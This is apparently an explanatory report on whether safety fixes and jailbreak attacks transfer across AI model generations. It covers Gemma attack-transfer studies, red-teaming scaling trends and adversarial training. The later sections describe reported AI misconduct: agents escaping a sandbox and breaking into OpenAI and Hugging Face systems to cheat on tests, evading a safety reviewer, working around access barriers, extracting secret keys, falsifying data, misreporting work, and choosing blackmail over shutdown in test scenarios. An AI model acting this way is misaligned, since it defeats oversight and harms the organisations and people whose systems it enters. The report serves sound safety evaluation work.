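| Test | 3.1 base | 3.1 base plus 3.0's change | 3.0 tuned by Meta | 3.1 tuned by Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
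| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 56.6 | 79.8 | 81.1 | 86.5 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 19.3 | 29.9 | 28.8 | 50.3 |
| ARC-C (school science) | 79.2 | 82.9 | 82.4 | 83.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 21.9 | 32.6 | 31.5 | 31.3 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 66.8 | 65.1 | 64.9 | 72.9 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 36.4 | 83.3 | 76.6 | 80.5 |

The old weight change made the new base model follow instructions well. But on five of the six tests, it scored within 1.3 points of the old tuned model, so the developer mostly got the old model's abilities back. On MATH, most of Llama 3.1's advantage came from its newer fine-tuning. When Lin and colleagues added that newer weight change to the old 3.0 base model, its score rose to 44.7%, compared with 28.8% for the old tuned model.

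Weight changes from fine-tuning an older model also improved a newer one in some languages. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.0 Instruct separately on Malagasy, Turkish and Sinhala, then added each resulting weight change to Llama 3.1 Instruct. On a general knowledge test, accuracy rose from 27.6% to 32.3% in Malagasy and from 27.7% to 43.2% in Turkish. In Sinhala it fell slightly, from 33.0% to 32.3%, because Llama 3.1 already did better than the fine-tuned Llama 3.0. An old weight change is only worth adding if the fine-tuned old model still does better than the new model alone.

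The two versions also have to be similar. Lin and colleagues took five saved copies of OLMo 2, an open model, from different points in its initial training. They fine-tuned each on the same mathematics data and added the resulting changes to the other copies. The last copy scored 65.5% on GSM8K without fine-tuning and 75.5% with its own. These are its scores after adding a change from an earlier copy, and after further fine-tuning on top of that:

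| Source of the change | Change alone | Change, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| First copy | 19.6% | 78.6% |
| Second copy | 17.3% | 78.7% |
| Third copy | 70.3% | 78.8% |
| Fourth copy | 77.1% | 77.2% |

The change from the second-to-last copy worked slightly better than fine-tuning the last copy itself, while changes from the two earliest copies ruined the last copy's performance. Lin and colleagues conclude that the method works best when two models are *linearly connected*, meaning roughly that the weights can move in a straight line from one model to the other without passing through a much worse model. Weak base models also made poor use of changes from other copies, even when those changes helped them.

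These experiments tested abilities and languages, not whether a fix for a specific harmful behaviour carries over. A weight change contains everything fine-tuning taught the old model, so it could transfer an unwanted habit, such as GPT-5.1's goblin metaphors, along with the corrections. The two are hard to separate, so the developer would also have to test the new model for the old model's faults.

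Further fine-tuning made the choice of weight change matter much less. All four starting points in the table then did better than fine-tuning the last copy from scratch, including the two that had ruined that copy before the further fine-tuning. The copies that Lin and colleagues tracked during training also learned faster. This approach requires the fine-tuning data, so a developer who keeps only the old weight change cannot use it.

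## Whether attacks found on one model generation work on the next

Developers also keep the attacks that made an old model misbehave and replay them on its successor. If an attack fails on the new model, the developers may have fixed the weakness, or the attack may have been so specific to the old model that it would work on few others. Searching for new attacks on the new model helps distinguish between these explanations.

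### Four generations of Gemma

Gemma is Google's family of freely downloadable models. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, ran the same automated search for attacks on four Gemma generations released between 2024 and 2026, then replayed the attacks found on each generation against the other three.

The search started from the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a public test collection. In each of 200 rounds, a program altered and combined earlier prompts, tried 50 new ones on the model, and sorted them into a grid. Each cell stood for one combination of approach, way of writing the text and category of harm, and the program kept only the best prompt for each cell. This stopped the grid from filling up with variations on a single trick. Mitra ran the search three times on each model, with different random choices, and called each finished grid an archive.

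A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, judged the responses. An attack succeeded if the response was not a refusal and contained harmful content. The table shows success rates for the archives on the model they were built against, averaged over the three runs, and for the 400 original requests.

| | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7 billion | 9 billion | 12 billion | 31 billion |
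| Whole archive | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| Cybercrime prompts | 70.4% | 47.2% | 83.3% | 1.9% |
| Misinformation prompts | 7.4% | 16.7% | 79.6% | 52.8% |
| Original requests, unaltered | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |

Gemma 3 was easier to attack than its predecessor, Gemma 2. Its lowest result in any run was 32.9%, while Gemma 2's highest was 30.6%. Gemma 3 was the first generation to accept images, and Mitra suspects that this design change disrupted its safety training. But Gemma 4 also accepts images and was the hardest to attack, so the cause could equally be something else in Gemma 3's training.

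The main weakness also moved from cybercrime to misinformation. A test suite made from Gemma 1's failures would have contained more cybercrime than anything else and very little misinformation. Gemma 4 would have done well on it, even though about half of the misinformation prompts in its own archives worked. That share varied widely between runs.

When Mitra replayed the archives on other generations, between 1.4% and 7.9% of the prompts succeeded. The rate was lowest on Gemma 4, at 1.4% to 2.8%, and was 4.5% to 6.7% on Gemma 3. Fresh searches on these two models succeeded between four and nine times as often. On both models, the replayed attacks succeeded less often than the 400 unaltered requests. This last comparison is loose because the archives and the original requests cover the categories of harm in different proportions, but tuning an attack to one generation doesn't seem to have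 helped much against another.

### The correction

These figures come from the November version of Mitra's paper. The first version counted every response that was not a refusal as a success, which made transfer look common:

| Archives replayed on | Harmful responses | All responses that were not refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 4.7–7.9% | 49–52% |
| Gemma 3 | 4.5–6.7% | 44–46% |
| Gemma 4 | 1.4–2.8% | 14–18% |

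A model can respond to an attack with something relevant but harmless, or misunderstand it. Counting such responses as successful attacks overstated harmful transfer by a factor of 6 to 16, and success on the model originally attacked by a factor of 2 to 3. Excluding them did not affect the order of the four models, but it completely changed the finding about transfer.

Mitra also withdrew a claim of statistical significance for the differences between generations. With three runs per model, there are 20 ways to divide the six results for two models into two groups of three. In two of those, one model has all three of the highest results, so the p-value can't be lower than 2/20, or 0.10. The first version reported values of about 0.03 because of a programming error.

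The judge is still a weak point. Mitra had a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, check 52 responses. It confirmed 34 of the small judge's 46 verdicts of harm, including 6 of 9 for misinformation. Overall, the two judges agreed about harm only slightly more often than they would by chance. All 52 responses had scored highly with the small judge, so the check gives little idea of how much harm that judge missed. The study also covers only one family of models and only text-only attacks.

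### Why other studies find more transfer

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, used a similar search on models of the time and found that attacks kept about 50% of their success, on average, when replayed on a different model. Part of the gap between this and Mitra's result is a matter of division. Mitra's rates are shares of all the prompts in an archive, and most of those prompts had not worked on the original model either. Almost all of the prompts in Samvelyan and colleagues' archives had. Dividing each transfer rate by the success rate on the original model makes the two studies easier to compare:

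| Attacks built on → replayed on | Success on the original | Success after replay | Share of success kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 → Gemma 4 | 33.7% | 2.4% | 7% |
| Gemma 4 → Gemma 3 | 12.3% | 4.5–6.7% | 37–54% |
| Mistral 7B → Llama 3 8B | 96% | 10% | 10% |
| Llama 3 8B → Mistral 7B | 90% | 82% | 91% |
| Llama 2 7B → Llama 3 8B | 95% | 57% | 60% |
| Llama 3 8B → Llama 2 7B | 90% | 36% | 40% |

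Recurrence is the share of the old model's failures that the new one repeats. The last column gives an upper limit on it, because some attack prompts may have worked on the new model but not on the old one. For Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 the limit is 7%, not far from the 10% that Meta found between successive versions of Llama 2.

The first four rows also suggest that whether an attack transfers depends heavily on which model is safer. Attacks that work on a safer model usually work on a weaker one, but the reverse is rare. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports the same pattern from a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Attacks that worked on the most robust models transferred to others 44% to 81% of the time, while attacks on the weakest models rarely worked on stronger ones. A successor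 is usually meant to be safer, so old attacks will tend to fail on it even if it has many weaknesses of its own.

Relative safety only partly explains how well attacks transfer between generations. Gemma 3 was less safe than both of its predecessors, yet attacks found on them kept at most 35% of their success on it.

The number of tries matters too. Samvelyan and colleagues took four responses to each prompt and counted a success if any of them was harmful. Mitra took one response, with randomness switched off. If a prompt draws a harmful response with probability $p$, the chance of at least one in $n$ independent tries is

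$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A prompt that works on 10% of single tries therefore has a 34% chance of working at least once in four tries and a 65% chance in ten. The 57% success rate of Llama 2's attacks on Llama 3 could correspond to a single-response rate as low as 19% if all the prompts were equally effective. If each prompt either always worked or never did, the single-response rate would also be 57%.

What counts as harm can matter even more, as it did in Mitra's first version. In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) tested 14 recent models on attacks from a public contest to make an AI payment agent send money where it shouldn't. In one of the contest's settings, 63% of the prompts led every model to make a payment, but to a recipient the rules allowed. Across the three settings that restricted recipients, only 73 of 2,809 attacks got any model to pay a forbidden one, and the most widely successful attack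 worked on five models. These are not pure transfer rates, because many of the attacks may never have worked on the original agent, but they show how much the result can depend on which outcome is counted.

The kind of prompt may explain some of the remaining gap. Five of the six ways of writing text in Mitra's grid disguise the request, while Samvelyan and colleagues' prompts were mostly in ordinary language. Recent models resist fixed disguises well. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tried such disguises about 47,000 times on each of two Anthropic models and succeeded less than 0.2% of the time. Smaller models may also misread a disguised request and give a harmless answer, which would fit the many responses in Mitra's results that were neither refusals nor harmful.

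Finally, some pairs of models are more alike than others. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested 10,329 stored attacks on 20 open models, including early versions of Gemma. They measured the similarity of two models with harmless prompts. For each of 10,000 prompts, they found the 100 others that a model represents internally in the most similar way. If $G$ and $G'$ are the sets of neighbouring pairs for the two models, their similarity is

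$$\frac{|G \cap G'|}{|G \cup G'|}$$

They then took ten responses to each attack. They used the average harmfulness of one model's responses, which they call the attack's strength, to predict whether the other model's worst response would be seriously harmful. This always worked well for very similar models, but only sometimes for less similar ones.

Training one model to imitate another's harmless answers also made attacks found on the imitator work better on the model it imitated. A developer who trains a new model partly on its predecessor's answers might therefore pass on some weaknesses, even after removing every harmful example. This could be one reason why attacks on early Grok models often worked on later ones with minimal adaptation. *REPRO* (2026) reports this pattern but did not measure how often it occurred. The Gemma generations differ a lot in size and design, so the low transfer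 of attacks between them may not be typical of smaller updates.

### Attackers that fall behind

A fresh search can also miss failures if the attacker is less capable than the new model. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 pairings of attacker and target language models. Stronger models were better attackers, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker.

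They described this with a simple formula. Let $a$ and $t$ be the attacker's and the target's scores on MMLU-Pro, the multiple-choice test, and let $s$ be the share of harmful requests on which the attacker succeeds at least once. The middle trend across their targets is

$$\ln\frac{s}{1-s} = 1.73\left(\ln\frac{a}{1-a}-\ln\frac{t}{1-t}\right)-0.79$$

The strongest attackers in the study scored about 62%. For an attacker at that level, the formula gives these predictions:

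| Target's score | Predicted attack success |
|---|---|
| 40% | 68% |
| 62% | 31% |
| 80% | 9% |
| 90% | 2% |

A developer who runs the same attacker on every new model may find fewer and fewer failures, partly because the models are becoming more capable relative to the attacker. Panfilov and colleagues expect human testers to become less effective in the same way as models become more capable than they are.

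The trend is a correlation, and safety training can move a model far from it. Four early Llama models were much harder to attack than their scores predicted, but later Llama models returned to the trend. Gemma 3 is probably an exception in the other direction, since it was easier to attack than Gemma 2 with the same search. General ability also poorly predicts how well a specially trained attacker will do. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model the company trained to attack others. In a copy of an earlier public competition, that model found successful prompt injections against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers.

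Using a stronger attacker for each new model creates a different problem. Franco attacked three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests, using both one-shot attacks and adaptive attacks, which could change in response to the model's answers. Franco counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed.

| | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
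| Adaptive attacks | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| One-shot attacks | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Both together | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |

Fable 5.1 looks three times as vulnerable as Fable 5, but Franco attacked it with a newer model. Running the newer attacker on Fable 5 too would show how much of the rise comes from the change of attacker. That change probably doesn't explain all of the rise, because a stronger attacker should have done better everywhere, yet adaptive attacks on child safety succeeded about half as often on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5.

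Fable 5 also gave no answer to 44% of the attacks, compared with 24% for Fable 5.1. Among the attacks that got an answer, the two models' rates for adaptive attacks were much closer, at 9.7% and 12.1%. The gap for one-shot attacks hardly changed, with rates of 0.7% and 9.5%, so the main evidence for a real decline comes from the one-shot attacks.

The three models had largely different weaknesses. Cybersecurity attacks succeeded 9.2% of the time on Opus 4.8, but 0.3% on Fable 5 and 1.2% on Fable 5.1. Both later models would nearly always have passed cybersecurity tests built from Opus 4.8's failures.

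### Training on the old attacks

Samvelyan and colleagues also tested whether training on stored attacks protects a model against new ones. They ran their search 15 times against Llama 2 7B, which gave them 1,500 attacks. They trained the model to refuse 1,200 of these and kept the other 300 for testing.

| Attacks on Llama 2 7B | Success before training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| The 300 stored attacks kept for testing | 92% | 0.3% |
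| A new search against the current model | 92% | 39% |

The model had never seen the 300 test attacks, but they came from searches against the version from before this training. A developer who looked only at those attacks would have thought the problem was solved. The new search shows that the training did protect the model against new attacks, but far less than the stored ones suggested. Because it used the same search program, it doesn't show how the model would fare against different attackers. The success rate of attacks from one other method fell from 14% to zero.

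OpenAI has trained each major model since GPT-5.3 on attacks from GPT-Red or its predecessors. An early version of GPT-Red found a type of prompt injection that worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time, but worked on GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol also failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, in which the user tries to override instructions that should take priority. OpenAI had kept the situations in this test out of training, so the result is good evidence that the protection extends to new situations. But it is weak evidence about other attackers, because GPT-5.6 had trained against GPT-Red itself.

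### Static and adaptive attacks on GPT-6 Astra

The tests of GPT-6 Astra go further because some used attackers that had played no part in its training. The simplest test again used an attacker that had, GPT-Red. Astra resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect prompt injections (attacks hidden in material the model reads), up from 96.23%, so the failure rate fell by a factor of about 18.

OpenAI assembled a fixed set of jailbreak prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity because older sets had become too easy. It had already shortened one older set for GPT-5.2 by removing every prompt that all its models handled safely. Attacker models wrote the new prompts to break earlier GPT models, and half came from a *held-out attacker*, one that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. Astra refused at high rates, while GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 refused less often. On a set of cybersecurity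 jailbreaks, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

Astra could not have learned the habits of the attacker behind the held-out half from training examples, so its refusals on that half are evidence that the training generalised. But this attacker was also trying to break earlier models, so the selection effect still biases the results in Astra's favour.

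The Gray Swan test compares Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol more fairly. Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, runs public competitions in which people attack leading models with indirect prompt injections. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it built the competitions with the UK AI Security Institute, a US government centre and several developers, including OpenAI. For the test, Gray Swan replayed 1,810 attacks from the early 2026 rounds on both models. Those rounds took place before OpenAI released either model, so neither was an obvious target, and the attacks came from people outside OpenAI.

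The estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that would be about 0.6% and 2.1% per attempt. Some scenarios are probably much easier to attack than others, so the average for single attempts could be higher. OpenAI says the tested version of Astra had its safeguards switched on, which may account for some of the improvement. The result is good evidence that Astra resists other people's attacks better than its predecessor, but the attacks were stored, so nobody could adjust them to Astra's answers.

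OpenAI tested that separately, with attackers that converse with the model and change their approach as it answers. These attackers weren't used in training, and OpenAI describes them as quite different from those that were. They also attacked Astra directly, so the test doesn't depend on old attacks still working on a new model. This makes it the most relevant of these tests to new jailbreaks.

The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of $n$ attempts. A model that fails 1% of the time, independently on each attempt, would pass 90% of the time with 10 attempts but only 37% with 100. Astra did better than earlier models on this test, which OpenAI calls promising evidence of generalisation. But the attackers came from OpenAI's own earlier testing exercises, and outsiders may think of approaches that its testers did not.

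## A test built from an incident: GPT-6 Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit flaws in software. Agents running on an unreleased research model and on GPT-5.6 Sol escaped their isolated test environment, communicated through unauthorised channels, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were mainly trying to cheat on their test tasks by finding the answers elsewhere.

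The tasks came from ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into a given program and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The agents rarely gave up, and the research model's training had sometimes rewarded it for getting around limits, for instance when an agent copied a program it was supposed to recreate.

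OpenAI responded by expanding its use of graders that score how a model did a task as well as whether it finished, and that reward it for reporting a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping. It also began building training environments that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions and stay within their permissions on long tasks. Models of Astra's class must now pass alignment tests before OpenAI's staff can use them. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, which it released on September 3, was not involved in the incident.

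### The planted target

To test whether a new model would behave the same way, OpenAI took some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted a second flag, which it calls a honeypot, in the systems around them. Reaching the honeypot takes about as much work as solving one of the easier tasks. But it is outside the assignment, so a well-behaved model should leave it alone however often its legitimate attempts fail.

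At maximum reasoning effort, the setting that lets a model think longest, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of runs. OpenAI reports that Astra never did. Astra solved the assigned task in only 1.3% of runs and failed the rest without mounting such an attack.

OpenAI has published other figures for GPT-5.6 Sol on this test. It gave 56% in a post two days before the launch and 48.2% in the launch post, and did not explain the difference. The 48.2% may count only successful attacks. When OpenAI later ran a slightly updated version of the test, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 59.6% of runs and succeeded in 53.0%. That gap of 6.6 points is close to the 7.2 points between 55.4% and 48.2%.

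Another result in the launch post supports this reading. OpenAI lists a score of 0.29% for GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of whether models evade a safety reviewer. This matches the 0.3% of runs in which the model exploited a gap in the reviewer's set-up, not the 5% in which it tried to get round the reviewer at all. According to a note in the post, scores are "the maximum at any effort". If that means the best score, which here is the lowest, the 48% could also come from a lower effort setting.

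Astra made no attacks in the test, but this does not prove that it never would. Even 1,000 independent runs without an attack would be compatible with a true attack rate of up to about 0.3%.

The 55.4% also overstates the difference users would notice, because OpenAI ran the test without its usual safeguards. OpenAI found its production set-up and instructions could make models more than a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure on these tasks. If that held for GPT-5.6 Sol, its rate would fall to about half a percent.

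The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol also favours Astra, because the test is based on an incident that Sol took part in. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna wasn't involved, so it is a fairer baseline. It attempted an attack in 19.7% of runs, and its successor, GPT-6 Luna, made no attempts. The improvement therefore isn't only due to choosing a test that GPT-5.6 Sol was likely to fail.

### OpenAI's case for generalisation

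OpenAI argues that Astra learned something broader than how to pass this test. It says it did not build training environments with planted targets to match the test or reproduce the incident. Training penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks, and the test measures whether the effect of that training carries over to an unfamiliar temptation.

OpenAI also built two tests after Astra had finished training. The first uses Auto-review, a separate model that checks certain risky commands in OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. Each run starts after Auto-review has blocked a command. The model being tested may stop or look for a safer method, but it fails if it retries something similar or exploits a weakness in the reviewer's set-up. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 5% of the time, nearly always by retrying, and Astra never failed.

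In the second test, the model runs into a barrier, such as an error message denying access. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of these situations are low-stakes, and OpenAI's other safeguards would probably have stopped many of the attempts.

These two results are good evidence that Astra didn't just memorise test cases, because the cases did not exist while it was training. But OpenAI says only that it built the planted-target test after the incident, not that Astra's training had ended by then.

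OpenAI revised the system card on September 9, six days after the launch, to clarify which tests it had built after training and how the planted-target test related to training and to the incident. It also expanded its discussion of limitations, cautioning that an absence of failures in these tests does not establish that Astra is reliable in other settings. The planted-target test, for example, covers only two services during unusually hard security tasks. OpenAI said readers should also consider the failures that remain, the signs that Astra recognises tests, and the limits of its monitoring.

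The statement about training leaves open the possibility that Astra was trained against the same behaviour the test measures, without ever encountering a planted target. In the incident report, published eight days before Astra, OpenAI said that many of its alignment methods had been in development well before the incident, and that it was now applying them more widely "alongside new targeted remediations" for each kind of misbehaviour it had observed. It was already building many of these advances into its next generation of models, but it did not specify which ones had reached Astra. If Astra was trained against the behaviour, its score would show that the fix works on new inputs, but not that it prevents new kinds of failure.

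### Results further from the incident

If Astra had learned only to avoid a repeat of the incident, it should have improved little elsewhere. The table starts with tests that resemble the incident and ends with ordinary coding work. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking the planted target | 55.4% | 0% | 100% |
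| Following improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% | 100% |
| Trying to get round Auto-review | 5% | 0% | 100% |
| Working around a warning | 64% | 19% | 70% |
| Causing a bad outcome in workplace tasks | 18.8% | 3.4% | 82% |
| The same, with the default rules on asking for approval | 8.0% | 3.0% | 63% |
| Serious misbehaviour in simulated internal coding | 0.135% | 0.063% | 53% |
| Minor misbehaviour in simulated internal coding | 19.5% | 13.6% | 30% |

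The message-board test also grew out of the incident. An agent with a browsing task comes across a simulated board with messages urging it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. OpenAI repeatedly revised the test to draw out bad behaviour. Astra still engaged with the board in 27% of runs, compared with 84% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra never complied with the messages.

The workplace tests cover email, web browsing, sales software and similar applications. The instructions are ambiguous and the permissions complicated, but every task has a safe solution. Unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 6.8%, and data leaks from 14.1% to 4.3%. OpenAI trained Astra to take care with consequential actions and to ask for approval when its instructions require it, so these results partly measure what Astra was directly trained to do. Under the default approval rules, GPT-5.6 Sol does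 much better and Astra's advantage shrinks.

The coding results come from a deployment simulation on 54,218 real tasks from OpenAI staff, similar to the company's earlier comparison of GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4. A monitoring model flagged serious misbehaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. It flagged GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times and Astra 34 times. Because these counts are small, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 30% to 69%, assuming the flags are independent.

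This is the most useful comparison for judging how the models behave in ordinary work, because OpenAI did not design the tasks to provoke misbehaviour. But the monitor relies partly on the reasoning a model writes before it acts. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in that reasoning, so the monitor may have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour than of Sol's.

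Some of the remaining serious failures resemble those in the incident. While investigating duplicate notifications, Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages without asking. In another task, it changed a safeguard that was blocking a software release. Astra was also flagged more often than GPT-5.6 Sol for searching for login details, even though the agents in the incident had relied on login details they found online.

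GPT-6 Sol, which OpenAI trained with the same types of data and methods as Astra, shows a similar pattern. It never attacked the planted target, but it followed the message board's instructions in 11% of runs. It worked around warnings only modestly less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulated coding, it received 42 serious flags, 36% fewer than the 66 GPT-5.6 Sol received on the same tasks.

### The critics' case

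In its launch post, OpenAI called Astra the world's "most intelligent and aligned model". Transformer, a publication that covers AI, acknowledged that extensive results in the system card suggest an improvement over earlier models, but called the most important evidence "questionable at best". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the incident, was not encouraged that specific misbehaviours had gone from frequent to almost absent. Transformer quoted him as saying this suggested "papering over specific problems rather than solving the underlying misaligned drives".

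If Greenblatt's explanation is right, the largest gains should be in the tests closest to the incident. The table mostly fits this, with three reductions to zero at the top and smaller ones further down. But part of the pattern also has a more innocent explanation. Attacking a planted target is a clear violation, and a model can learn never to do it. It is harder to judge whether trying another route after an error message breaks a rule, so even a model with good intentions might sometimes get this wrong.

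Two results do not fit the pattern. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models. Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000, a reduction of more than 99%, even though the task had nothing to do with hacking. Apollo put little weight on Astra's low rates of misbehaviour, partly because Astra often mentioned in its reasoning that it was being tested. The other exception is the rise in searches for login details, which training aimed narrowly at the incident should have reduced.

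Astra was also more honest about its work than GPT-5.6 Sol. On coding tasks that OpenAI chose to draw out dishonesty, Sol misrepresented what it had done four times as often as Astra. When a search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to mention this ten times as often as Astra. The second result is weaker evidence of generalisation, since OpenAI had already trained GPT-5 on tasks with broken tools.

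Critics also argue that a model could recognise the planted-target test and behave well only because it expects someone to check. Astra often reasoned about how it would be graded, mostly about whether the task was intentionally impossible. But GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about that too, and about the planted target itself, and still attacked in more than half of its runs. Recognising the test can't by itself explain the difference, so the models must also have responded differently to what they recognised. Astra could have learned to avoid misbehaviour that it expects someone to catch.

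The coding simulation provides some evidence against this. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model wrote about being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This check cannot detect suspicions that a model doesn't write down.

The strongest evidence for the critics comes from the UK AI Security Institute. The institute put Astra in simulations of difficult security tests where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra went outside the task in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet, including by attacking simulated open-source projects. It went outside the task in 2 of 500 runs when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly.

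This setting is much closer to the incident than workplace software is. The model had to infer the limit in both the institute's first version and OpenAI's planted-target test, but Astra overstepped it in 12% of the institute's runs and none of OpenAI's. Its perfect score on the planted target did not carry over even to a fairly similar situation. The institute's published findings include no figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, so they don't show whether Astra improved on that model.

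Astra often considered whether the institute's environment was simulated and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only when it rightly believed that nothing was real, the result would be much weaker evidence of how it behaves in the real world. The institute was still investigating whether this was the case. It also noted that other companies' models had wrongly described real systems as simulated before acting outside their task. Astra misbehaved here despite its suspicions, so suspecting a test does not always make it behave well.

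OpenAI's comparison with other companies' models rests on little data. Its launch post gives results for Claude models on only one alignment test, which covers safe computer use. Astra had a bad outcome in 2.4% of the tasks, compared with 9.5% for Claude Fable 5.1, the best-scoring Claude model. The difference is large, but the test covers only one kind of behaviour.

### Scenarios and reasons

Anthropic has compared narrow and broad fixes more directly. In 2025 it published tests that put models in fictional dilemmas, such as a choice between blackmailing an engineer and being shut down. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail up to 96% of the time. The longer technical account, also titled *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), describes how the researchers looked for training that would prevent such behaviour in general.

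The researchers started with Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of runs, averaged over tests for blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. The model was pretrained before Anthropic published the scenarios, so its pretraining data could not have included descriptions of them. They then had Claude write thousands of similar scenarios and trained the model on responses in which it did not take the unethical option.

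In a second version, they told the model to consider its values while it wrote the training responses, then removed this instruction before training. The responses now explained why the model was acting as it did. In a third dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, and Claude gives a careful answer based on its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how it wants Claude to behave. This dataset contained no scenarios like those in the first two. The table gives the size of each dataset in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads.

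| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, good actions with reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Showing the model good behaviour in situations almost identical to the test helped surprisingly little. Including the reasons for that behaviour worked far better, and training on the advice matched the best scenario training with one twenty-eighth of the data. Some comparisons with equal numbers of examples gave similar results, so the amount of data does not explain the benefit of including reasons.

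The models trained on scenarios and on advice differed more clearly on a separate automated audit of other kinds of misbehaviour than on these tests. Training on similar scenarios brought no improvement on the audit, while the model trained on advice did best overall. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training against a test can be risky, because it removes the visible sign of a problem while leaving most of the problem in place.

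Anthropic saw the same thing in a released model. After it trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the artificial scenarios, the model's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations very different from those scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have that training. The two models differed in other ways too, so this comparison is less controlled than the experiments.

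The advice set taught reasons, but its success also depended on a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, barely better than with no extra training. Good answers were therefore essential, and changing the situation from the model's own dilemma to a user's achieved little by itself.

In another experiment, broad training on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well also reduced blackmail, from 65% to 19%, although the material had nothing to do with the test scenario. When Anthropic then applied reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, the models that had started out better aligned kept their lead. But Anthropic later explored simulated deployments outside the original tests and found new problems, including agents altering records and hiding a code change.

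OpenAI's description of Astra's training resembles Anthropic's broader approach. The company says it taught Astra to apply OpenAI's published principles through many varied examples, aiming to develop judgement that carries over to new situations. Astra's results look better than those of a purely narrow fix, since serious misbehaviour also fell by about half in ordinary coding tasks. But the targeted remediations and the broader training changed at around the same time, so these results don't show how much each contributed. OpenAI could find out by training two models that differ only in whether they receive the targeted remediations, then comparing them on tests unlike the incident.

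## Replaying old conversations through a new model

OpenAI's comparison of Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on real coding tasks was a *deployment simulation*. In this method, a developer takes recent conversations with the old model, removes one of its replies, and has the new model write a replacement. Like a test made from old failures, this method uses past inputs, but the developer picks them at random.

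### The procedure

Williams and colleagues, who tested the method at OpenAI, describe five steps:

1. The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. For each one, they keep the conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in a set-up as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated auditor searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded yet.
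4. The developer adds any important new kinds to the list of known ones, settles on a grader for each kind, and counts how many replies each grader flags. The share of flagged replies is the forecast.
5. After release, the developer runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the two rates.

Suppose a user sent six messages about a tax return and the developer happens to pick the fourth. The new model sees the first four messages and the old model's first three answers, then writes its own fourth answer. The simulation stops there because the user wrote the fifth message in response to the old model's fourth answer. In early trials, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

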